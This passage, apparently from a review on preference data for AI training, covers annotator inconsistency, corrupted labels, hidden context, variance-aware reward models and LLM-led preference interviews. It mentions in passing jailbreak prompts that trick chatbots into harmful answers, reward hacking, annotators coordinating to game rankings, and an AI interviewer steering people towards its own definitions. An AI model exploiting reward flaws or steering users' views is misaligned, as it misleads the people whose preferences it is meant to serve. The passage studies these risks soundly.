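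Sorting the cases into categories also depended on the researchers' own judgement. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the cases with subjective or value-laden content. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but the criterion made this result likely. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently and that nobody could observe what the annotators were thinking.

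Some of the non-attitudes could well be slips. One person gave scores of 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container that hobbyists hide for others to find). Most people prefer accurate explanations, so she may have misread it or moved the slider carelessly. The annotator who scored the greeting may have compared it with other replies, if any were on the screen. Two or three scores are too few to establish why someone's scores differed, and they can't show a change of mind at all.

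### The same moral choice on ten days

Repeating a question more times gives a better measure of how often people change their answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. They held ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. In the larger of their two studies, six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The results cover the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions.

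Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and over 99% of answers favoured the same patient. The other three were hard. In one of these, the first patient stood to gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant, had waited five years, was underweight and could work 20 hours a week after the transplant. The second stood to gain 20 years, had no dependants, had waited three years, was obese and could work 40 hours a week. In this pair, 53% of answers favoured the first patient.

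Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the percentage of times a participant gave her more common answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks the first patient 16 times out of 20 is 80% stable. Average stability was at least 99% on each easy pair and between 86% and 88% on the hard ones.

The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would average about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. The participants scored well above that, though they varied a lot. On each hard pair, between 15 and 23 of them chose the same option every time, while three or four split their choices almost evenly. Only five people were fully consistent on all six pairs.

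Carelessness is a poor explanation for participants' different answers to the same hard pairs. The researchers discarded any session in which a participant failed an attention check by giving a kidney to someone whose life the transplant would shorten by years. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over choices that departed from their usual one.

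| Hard pair | Stability | Average time for the usual choice | Average time for the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Second | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Third | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

The median time also rose, from 6 seconds to 8 on every pair, so a few long interruptions, such as a person looking away from the screen, can't explain the difference.

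Participants seem to have been least consistent when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to factors such as years of life and waiting time, then used those weights to score both patients. On the hard pairs, people were less consistent when the two scores were closer, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This test is partly circular because the researchers also used the repeated pairs to estimate the weights, so a person who split their choices on a pair would tend to get similar scores for its two patients.

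Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session, then had the models predict choices for millions of possible pairs. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people and 88.6% for models of an imaginary participant who always followed one fixed rule. The researchers conclude that real participants changed their way of deciding between sessions. That may be true, but the imaginary participant never wavers, and models of someone who wavers over close calls would also match less often, even if that person's priorities stayed the same.

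The participants were mostly in the United States and had nothing at stake. Those who completed at least half of a two-week study were probably also more diligent than the average annotator, so the average annotator's answers may be less stable. Other moral questions have produced similar results. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20% of people changed their answer on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

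### Defending a choice one did not make

Asking people for their reasons can be a poor way for developers to resolve inconsistent answers, as Wu (2026) shows in *Aligning to Illusions*. He adapted a 2005 experiment in which psychologists asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

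In Wu's version, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, they saw a single answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked to justify their choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Workers didn't detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 didn't report any.

In one case, a worker picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The worker praised that answer for its specific and accurate information.

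"Undetected" here means the worker didn't write that the answer was the wrong one. Wu used language models to classify the justifications, with some manual checks, and by this classification they were more mixed.

| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the answer the worker had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
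| Details from the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Only vague praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 cases in the third row clearly show people defending a choice they hadn't made. The 69 workers in the second row gave justifications that described the answer they had chosen while the other one was on the screen, which suggests that they still had some memory of their choice. Nine workers never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have realised only later, or they may have noticed and kept quiet, as people who depend on a requester's approval often do. Which of these happened matters for judging whether people know their own preferences, although Wu argues that it makes no difference to a developer, who gets the same record either way.

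The experiment shows that people can give sensible reasons for a choice they didn't make. A plausible justification is therefore weak evidence of why someone chose an answer, although it shows that they read something. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues checked annotators by having them give reasons for some of their choices. The 42 justifications would probably have passed that kind of check.

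A person can choose an answer for good reasons and then forget which of two similar texts it was, so it doesn't follow that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The workers made their choices before Wu swapped anything, and in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers. The pairs also came from a dataset with many close calls. The workers agreed with its existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and they would probably have noticed more swaps if one answer in each pair had been obviously bad. To learn whether their choices were stable, Wu would have had to ask them to choose again, which he lists as future work.

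However, the swap might influence a person's second choice. Wu cites earlier research in which people who believed they had chosen a face became more likely to choose it later. If the same happens with text, telling people what they prefer can partly create the preference.

### Whether inconsistent people have a preference

Findings like these invite a radical conclusion, that developers are often looking for preferences that don't exist. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

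1. People often give different answers to the same question.
2. A person who has a preference gives the same answer every time, unless something relevant changes.
3. The different answers are not due to slips or changes of mind.
4. Therefore, people often have no preference on these questions.
5. Developers ask annotators questions of this kind.
6. Therefore, there is often no preference for developers to find.

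Ghafouri and colleagues take a more moderate view. They place answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes to real preferences, with constructed preferences in between as a partial signal. The full argument is still worth testing, because if it were right, most work on preference data would be pointless.

The first premise is true of only some questions. Participants in the kidney study almost never changed their answers on easy pairs. Annotation also includes many easy pairs, such as a correct answer and a garbled one, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

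The second premise is the weakest. Economists and psychologists often use random-utility models, in which each option has a fixed value for a person but random variation affects each choice. The Bradley-Terry formula is a model of this kind when developers apply it to a single person. In these models, a person can have a preference and still contradict herself. If she picks one of two options with probability p, the chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is p² + (1 - p)².

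| Gap between the scores of the two drafts | Chance of picking the better-liked draft | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

A nurse clearly leans towards one draft when the gap is 1, but if she is asked twice, she gives different answers 39% of the time. A developer who saw only those two different answers might wrongly conclude that she has no preference.

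Two answers per person can't settle the matter for a whole group either. If every nurse leans towards D with a gap of 1, 61% of them will repeat their answer on average. The figure will be the same if 21% of the nurses have a fixed view and the other 79% toss a coin each time, which is closer to what Converse believed about voters. Asking each nurse ten times would distinguish the two cases, because about 4% of the first group would give the same answer every time, compared with 22% of the second.

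The kidney study repeated its questions often enough to test the random-utility reply, and the results support it for most participants. On each hard pair, between 20 and 25 people made their usual choice 80 to 99% of the time. Someone who decided by tossing a coin 20 times would make the same choice at least 80% of the time in only about 1 in 85 attempts. These people had a preference, but it was weak enough that they sometimes chose against it.

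One objection to the third premise is that annotators do have preferences but aren't paying attention, so clearer tasks and stricter screening would bring those preferences out. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and the type of content. The response times in the kidney study also count against inattention. Inattention is still a good explanation for some individual scores, such as the 47 for an answer that only repeated the question, but it doesn't explain why a change of wording lowered the average score for the reactor prompt by 15 points.

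Random utility also doesn't explain the reactor example well, and it explains the bets even less well. If each bet had one fixed value for each student, random variation would push some students towards one kind of reversal and some towards the other. It wouldn't lead 127 out of 173 to reverse in the same direction every time. The model can fit this result only if each bet has two values, one for choosing and one for pricing. The student then has a preference in each task, but no single preference behind both.

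The evidence suggests that on some questions people have no preference independent of how the developer asks, but not that they have no preferences at all. On those questions, the developer's wording and format can determine the nurse's answer, so he should choose ones that match the decision she makes on the ward.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the project, and a developer can check it cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, so that every annotator judges 15 to 20 items twice. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. This would identify annotators who answer almost at random, but it wouldn't separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. To do that, the developer would also have to reword some questions and see whether the answers move in a consistent direction.

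Repeating the question alone also can't distinguish a nurse who has no view from one who has weighed the two drafts and finds them equally good, since both will pick each draft about half the time. Boerstler and colleagues point out that indifference can be stable. The developer could test for indifference by slightly improving one draft, for example by adding the ward's phone number to D. A nurse who had found the drafts exactly equal should now pick D every time. If she still goes back and forth, she either has no view or hasn't worked out how to weigh a short summary against a complete one.

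## What unclear preferences do to the trained model

The developer trains the system on all the nurses' clicks together, whether they come from firm views, guesses or slips. Some of the differences between clicks cancel out in training, while others change what the system writes.

### One split from three groups of nurses

Suppose the nurses compare two new drafts. Draft A gives the patient's instructions as a daily checklist, and Draft B gives them in paragraphs. The nurses pick A 60% of the time. Very different groups of nurses could produce that result.

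| Who the nurses are | Picks of A | Same answer if asked twice | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it 6 times in 10 | 60% | 52% | Use A, since nobody minds much either way |
| 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 60% | 100% | Find out what divides them, and perhaps offer both |
| 20% always pick A and the other 80% guess | 60% | 60% | Ask the 20% what they know |

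The nurses who always pick A in the last row might be the ones who answer patients' questions by phone. They would have seen that patients follow checklists but lose track of paragraphs, and the other nurses wouldn't know this.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a 60:40 split into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, whichever group the clicks came from. The developer therefore can't tell from the reward model that he should talk to the nurses on the phones.

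The last stage of training can then turn a modest gap into something close to a rule. How far it goes depends on the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, often written β. If the starting model writes checklists and paragraphs equally often, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

odds of writing A = exp(score gap/β)

With β = 1, the trained system writes checklists 60% of the time, which matches the nurses' preferences. With β = 0.5, it writes them 69% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 98%. If the nurses are split into two groups with firm preferences, the 40% who want paragraphs would get them in fewer than 1 draft in 50 with β = 0.1.

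### Random and systematic mistakes

Random mistakes weaken a preference in the data without reversing it, just as deliberate flipping does when it protects annotators' privacy. Suppose that nurses would pick A 80% of the time if they never slipped, but they click the wrong draft with probability e. If p is the true rate, then

observed rate = p(1 - e) + (1 - p)e = p(1 - 2e) + e

If raters prefer answer A 80% of the time but record the wrong choice in 20% of comparisons, A wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. Its lead in score falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A stays ahead as long as the error rate is below 50%. The developer needs roughly three times as many comparisons to be equally sure of A's lead, which is expensive but possible.

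This only works if the error rate is the same for every pair. Suppose that, without errors, A would beat a standard draft 80% of the time and B would beat it 75% of the time. A is tiring to read, so nurses randomly pick the wrong draft in 30% of the pairs that include A, but in only 10% of the pairs that include B. The observed rates are then 62% for A and 70% for B, so these random errors lead the reward model to rank B above A.

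Systematic mistakes can reverse a preference even within a single pair. Suppose that 45% of nurses prefer the longer of two drafts, but a fifth of the labels go to the longer draft whatever it contains, perhaps because tired people take length as a sign of effort. The longer draft then wins 0.8 × 45% + 20% = 56% of the time. In this example, the longer draft wins a majority once such labels make up more than about 9% of all labels. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that most nurses prefer the longer draft.

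### Corrupting labels on purpose

Wu, who found that most annotators failed to notice swapped answers, also tested how much label error a reward model can tolerate. He took 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset Anthropic released in 2022 and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10, 20, 30 or 50% of them. He then trained reward models of two sizes, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and tested them on 8,552 unaltered comparisons.

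Wu measured the reward margin, the average gap between the score of the preferred answer and the score of the rejected one. By his estimate, the margin halved when 16% of the labels were wrong in the smaller model, and 33% in the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, barely moved at low rates. These are the results for the smaller model:

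| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Pairs on which the model picked a different winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Random swaps should shrink the margins without changing the order, and a developer can compensate with a lighter penalty, so smaller margins aren't necessarily harmful. The changes in order shown in the last column are more worrying. At 30% corruption, the model changed its pick on about 20% of pairs but lost only 4.5 points of accuracy, so roughly 12% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss most of these changes. Some of them might also have occurred if Wu had retrained on clean labels from a different random start.

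It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its pick on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were wrong and the data contained no information. When he swapped the 30% with the largest gaps, it changed its pick on 23%. The result for close calls may overstate the harm from real annotators. People do waver most on close calls, but annotators who guess would get about half of them right, whereas Wu reversed them all.

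Random errors in the labels led the model to systematically prefer longer answers, and this preference grew as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Even the model trained on pure noise tended to rank longer answers higher.

Wu also looked at what happens when a developer relies on a damaged reward model. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model was used to select the answer it scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N selection. Wu then scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. The answers selected by that model itself scored 0.335 points higher than a random answer. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% it was about zero. But with more answers to choose from, the top score rose for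 every reward model, including the one trained on noise, so a developer watching those scores would think the system was improving.

A model trained on random labels can't be expected to pick well, so the zero is less informative than the gradual decline before it. The judge was also the undamaged reward model, so the 0.335 partly reflects how that model scored its own choices. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning. His models are much smaller than the reward models that companies use, which he puts at 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, and he acknowledges that larger ones may tolerate more corruption. The dataset is old, and its labels were noisy even before the swaps. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time.

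Wu could reliably detect corruption of 20% or more when he had a clean model for comparison, but developers rarely have one. He mentions UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset that was released with a scoring bug. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and it took months for someone to find the bug by reading the data.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

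Removing annotators who answer inconsistently might protect a reward model, but it can also change which prompts the majority judges harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators from the 100-point harm ratings in PluriHarms, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Verdicts flipped because consistent and inconsistent annotators disagreed about harm. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Inconsistency and average rating had a correlation of -0.65, so the disagreement was more than random scatter around a shared opinion. A developer who drops the inconsistent annotators will get a stricter system.

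The 18.6% is somewhat uncertain because it's hard to match to either of the counts in the paper's appendix. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that 17 prompts flipped when they drew panels only from the consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half.

A bigger problem is that the analysis measured consistency across different prompts, since nobody answered the same question twice. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided that by the variation expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 gets a low ratio and counts as consistent, whereas someone who gives 80 to a request for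 methods and 10 to a question about keeping a friend safe gets a higher ratio, though she may have read more carefully. The 13 points may therefore partly reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge by detail.

There is other evidence that the disagreement is more than noise. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, reports that predictions tailored to each person were significantly more accurate than predictions based on a consensus. That could not happen if people who disagree with the consensus were only guessing. The annotators all lived in the US, and they rated English prompts rather than a system's answers.

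Ghafouri and colleagues showed that filtering changes the labels, but they call it an open question whether filtering improves a trained model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use those traits to screen out inconsistent people before hiring them.

### Information the reward model never gets

The phone-line nurses had a reason for picking A, but the reward model received only the ward notes, the drafts and the clicks. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for such missing information. It covers anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the annotator is, what criterion she applied and what day of the week it was.

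One example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to university. The company that runs it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 - 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, because they record which option each user prefers and not how much that user gains or loses. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives mentioning the grant a score 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

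Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating each of the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind for every answer, but in general the two rankings don't match. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number.

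The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. A nurse who wants checklists to win can pick a terrible draft over the best paragraph draft to lower the score of their main rival. She would have to guess how the developer uses her choices, but a group of annotators with the same goal could coordinate to do this.

To see what hidden context does in practice, the researchers used the same Anthropic dataset as Wu. In one half, annotators had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other, the less harmful one. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52% of jailbreaks. A model trained only on the harmlessness half did so for 4%, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. A model trained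 on both halves, without labels showing which was which, did so for 25%.

They addressed this with a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which should be wide where the two criteria conflict. When they compared answers by the low end of each range, one version of the model scored the harmful reply higher for only 13% of jailbreaks, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

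### Reward models that show disagreement

Researchers have since developed this idea in several directions. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from the problem of the 60:40 split. A developer can train on the share of people who picked each answer instead of on the majority's choice, but the Bradley-Terry formula can express disagreement only as a smaller gap. An alternative is to give each answer an average score r and a spread s, so that

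P(A over B) = Φ((rA - rB)/√(sA² + sB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A contested answer should get a large spread. But comparisons can't determine the size of the spread, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Fang and colleagues prove that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer solve this problem. One is whether the answer clears a low bar, and the other is whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar at 2, and a large number of nurses judge two drafts:

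| | Nurses who say it clears the low bar | Nurses who say it clears the high bar | Average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed draft | 84% | 16% | 1 | 1 |
| Contested draft | 60% | 40% | 1 | 4 |

Both drafts have the same average. Nearly everyone finds the agreed draft acceptable, but few think it excellent. Many nurses love the contested draft, and just as many reject it.

In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model and one of four datasets, the extra labels raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 72% to between 78 and 82%. These labels came from other AI models, not people, so some of the gain may come from what those models know about good answers, and the spreads may partly reflect their opinions. On a second benchmark, one version with the extra labels scored 58.2%, slightly below the plain Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%. Without the extra labels, a model with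 averages and spreads did about as well as Bradley-Terry.

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) allow for scores with more than one peak, which can occur when raters split into camps. They first looked at datasets in which several people had judged the same answer. In HelpSteer2, where people rated answers from 0 to 4, 43% of answers got helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, and 28% got ratings that formed separate clusters. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on 46% of pairs. They agreed far more about harm, giving identical judgements on 87% of examples. Ratings from only a few people can form clusters by chance, so these figures don't prove that the annotators were in firm camps.

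Their model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a score. Running it 32 times on the same answer gives 32 scores, which give a rough estimate of how opinions might be distributed. The scores formed separate groups for 63% of the answers on which people were polarised, but also for 38% of the answers on which they largely agreed. The model has learned something about disagreement, but its scores often split into groups when people's opinions don't.

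Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot with a reward model that gives a spread of scores, and the chatbot's result on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 59.4 to 74.8. Two ordinary reward models raised it to 73.6 and 71.5, so most of the improvement came from having any reward model at all. The spread of scores was more useful for finding doubtful cases. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 81% to 88% when it skipped the 30% of pairs where its predictions were least certain. A hospital could send those pairs to a nurse to judge.

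*RewardUQ* (2026) deals with the uncertainty a reward model has because it was trained on a limited number of comparisons. More data reduces this kind of uncertainty, but not the kind that comes from disagreement, since two groups of nurses who disagree will still disagree after a million comparisons.

Several of these methods lower the reward when it is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls this pessimism and makes a general case for it. Pessimism is sensible for jailbreaks, where some people's judgements point to real danger, but it would make the Pell Grant problem worse. The information helps a few students a great deal and annoys the rest, so judgements of it vary widely, and a pessimistic developer would lower its reward even further.

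### More data and better noise models

A developer might accept all this and still see no reason to change how he collects feedback. Random mistakes average out over enough comparisons, and statisticians have good models for mistakes that don't. Reward models have also improved a lot without representing disagreement. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison, the best model was Skywork-Reward-V2, which gives each answer a single score. It averaged 76.9 across the benchmarks, against 66.2 for their model. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design is better, but it does suggest that plenty of good data can matter more than a clever way of representing scores.

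Noise models are getting better too. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets annotators' reliability vary with the context and estimates it together with the reward. Given suitable information about the nurses, such a model might learn to give more weight to those who answer the phones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reports that discounting uncertain rewards kept safety violations near zero even with 10 to 30% noise in the annotations, while other systems got steadily worse. But the noise in that study was random, which is easier to handle.

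If nurses slip equally often on every pair, the developer can largely correct for these random mistakes by collecting more comparisons. More comparisons don't correct labels that always favour length, and the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that no number of comparisons is guaranteed to reveal who benefits most. High benchmark scores don't rule out these problems either. Many of the benchmark questions are about mathematics, code or facts and have a right answer, so they don't test preferences. Where the test labels come from people, they can contain the same bias as the training labels.

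A better noise model can correct a bias only if something in the data distinguishes the bias from a real preference. Suppose the developer adds a term for length so that the reward model can ignore clicks it attributes to length alone. This removes an error if nurses choose long drafts because they are tired, but it removes something they want if they choose them for the test results that long drafts contain. The clicks would be the same in both cases, but the developer could find out the reason by asking some nurses again when they are rested, or by having them choose between long and short drafts with the same content.

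Ghafouri and colleagues agree that models with extra terms for each annotator or item could fit many of the patterns in inconsistent answers. They object that a single noise term would not distinguish two cases that need different treatment. The developer should drop an answer from someone with no view, but rephrase the question if the answer depends on its wording.

Extra data could help explain the 60:40 split. Asking nurses to rate each draft on its own could separate those in firm camps from those who lean slightly towards A, because the first group would call one draft good and the other bad, while the second would call both acceptable. Nurses who guess might also give a mix of good and bad ratings, so to tell them from the camps, the developer would have to record who gave each answer and ask some nurses again.

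## Asking people through interviews, dialogues and public consultations

A developer can't tell from a nurse's clicks why she chose one draft over another. He could ask her what she wants from a discharge summary, but she may leave out much of what matters to her. When Bond and colleagues asked students a similarly broad question, the students missed more than half of their own objectives. A good interviewer asks narrower questions and bases each one on the previous answer. The nurse may not think of the weighing instruction when the developer asks what a summary should contain, but may mention it at once when he asks what patients phone the ward about.

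Interviews used to be too slow for AI training, because developers want judgements from thousands of people. Language models can now conduct the interviews, but like human interviewers, they can steer people towards a particular answer while helping them work out what they want.

### Questions written by a language model

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model gets a description of the task and the conversation so far, and is told to write the question whose answer would reveal the most. After a few minutes, a language model reads the whole conversation and predicts how the person would decide cases that never came up.

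Li and colleagues first let people talk freely with the model, but the model repeated itself or strayed from the task. They then limited each interview to one kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example from the study | Hospital counterpart (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | Would you read this article on fusion cuisine? | A patient lives alone and sees poorly. Should his summary still list every result? |
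| Yes or no | Do you enjoy articles about health and wellness? | Should a summary tell the patient what to do each morning? |
| Open | What are your hobbies, and why do you enjoy them? | What do patients phone the ward about in their first week at home? |

Each kind of question helps with a different difficulty. An edge case makes the nurse weigh two things she cares about against each other, which she may never have done. A yes/no question can remind her of something she forgot, and it takes little effort to answer. An open question can bring out things that neither the developer nor the model would have asked about, but she has to put her answer into words herself.

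A longer interview yields more information but costs the nurse more time. Li and colleagues express this as a quantity to minimise:

α × (effort of the person) + β × (distance between her decisions and the model's predictions)

The weights α and β depend on the job. A hospital might accept an hour of a nurse's time for a system that will write thousands of summaries, while a news app can't take more than a minute or two of a reader's time. In the experiments, everyone had up to five minutes, so the methods differed only in what they elicited in that time.

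The 388 participants were English speakers, mostly from the recruitment site Prolific. Each did one task using one method, then made a decision on each of a set of test cases.

| Task | Decision | Test cases | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Would you read this? | 16 | 183 |
| Moral reasoning | Is it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in this situation? | 28 | 121 |
| Email addresses | Does this look like a properly formed address? | 54 | 84 |

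Some people answered questions written by a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and others wrote a paragraph describing their own preferences. In the news task, two more groups labelled real articles.

Li and colleagues scored predictions by the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the model predicted an 80% chance that the person would say yes, it scored 0.8 for a yes and 0.2 for a no. The main measure averages the improvement over the five minutes, so earlier gains count for more. A method that gains 0.10 in the first minute and nothing after that averages 0.10, while one that gains 0.02 every minute ends at the same level but averages 0.06.

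On this measure, open questions did better than self-written descriptions for news articles and email addresses, and about as well for moral reasoning. They also did better than labelling articles in the news task. Much of the benefit was speed, because by the end of the five minutes the lead over the other methods was often too small to be statistically significant.

The email result overstates the benefit of interviews, because people's own descriptions of a valid address were a weak baseline. They made predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. Open questions led to much better predictions than these descriptions, but not significantly better ones than no information. When Li and colleagues used the newer GPT-4o to make predictions from the same conversations,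 open questions still had an advantage for news articles but no longer had one for email addresses.

People also overestimated how well they had described themselves. In the news task, they rated their own paragraphs' coverage 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For moral reasoning, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and less demanding when they only had to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions.

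An interviewer can still misunderstand a good answer. The model asked one person whether an email address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, and she said no. GPT-4o predicted that she would reject "user@domain.edu", but she later accepted it. Li and colleagues treat her first answer as noise, but she may have meant that a full stop isn't required.

Models can also get stuck on a topic. Mixtral, an open model that Li and colleagues tested, spent more than ten turns asking one person about his interest in post-apocalyptic fiction. When he asked to talk about running instead, it asked whether he had read about how running builds resilience for emergencies. Current models would probably do better, but a hospital that interviews nurses this way should read some of the transcripts, because a nurse who spends five minutes on abbreviations has no time to mention anything else.

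### A conversation that becomes a reward model

GATE asks people about their preferences but doesn't tell them what it has inferred. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) add that step in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* because they expect people to form many of their preferences during the conversation.

1. A person names a value, such as respect, that an AI system should follow.
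2. The system sorts recorded examples of behaviour into groups of similar ones and shows her a typical example from each group. She says whether each one is respectful and why.
3. A language model suggests which features she seems to be judging by, and lists others she could consider.
4. She says whether those features matter to her. If her idea of respect has changed, she can go back and revise her answers.
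5. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks her to judge that one too.
6. A language model receives the whole conversation and uses it to judge new examples on her behalf.

For the fifth step, the system calculates an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = 1 - |P(respectful) - P(disrespectful)|

If the model predicts a 95% chance that she would find an example respectful and a 5% chance that she would find it disrespectful, the score is 0.1, and her answer would probably add little. If the chances are 55% and 45%, the score is 0.9, so the system asks her about that example.

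The result is a reward model for one person that needs no separate training. In the hospital, Joan's conversation would produce a model that gives higher scores to complete summaries, and Teresa's would produce one that gives higher scores to short ones. The developer could then see how Joan and Teresa disagree. However, Blair and colleagues warn that calling a language model for every judgement could make a large training run too expensive.

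Blair and colleagues tried the system, built on GPT-3.5, with 30 people from the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 people watched a blue figure pick apples on a small grid where three other figures had their own orchards, and judged whether the blue figure behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The dialogues took 16 to 18 minutes on average. Participants then judged 50 cases, some of which the researchers used to test the predictions.

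The comparison system used examples and explanations in the same way but left out the reflective dialogue.

| | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Accuracy with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Gain, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 9 (5 to 13) | 12 (4 to 27) |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
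| The same kind of network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The accuracy figures in the respect study weight respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing would score 50%. Reflection improved accuracy, but 68% would still be too low for training anything important.

The last two rows suggest when personal interviews are worth doing. In the respect study, pooling everyone's labels produced a model no better than guessing, because people meant different things by the word. One person looked only at whether the figure stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others each used seven features. Only two participants used the same set. In the car study, most people wanted to save as many lives as possible and follow traffic rules, so ordinary labels worked well and clearly beat the dialogue. But the networks needed 30 labels from each person, while the dialogue system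 used only four examples for respect and six for the car.

### When the interviewer suggests the answer

In interviews after the respect study, several participants said their definition of respect had changed because of features the system suggested. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection. It could also mean that participants simply accepted GPT-3.5's definition.

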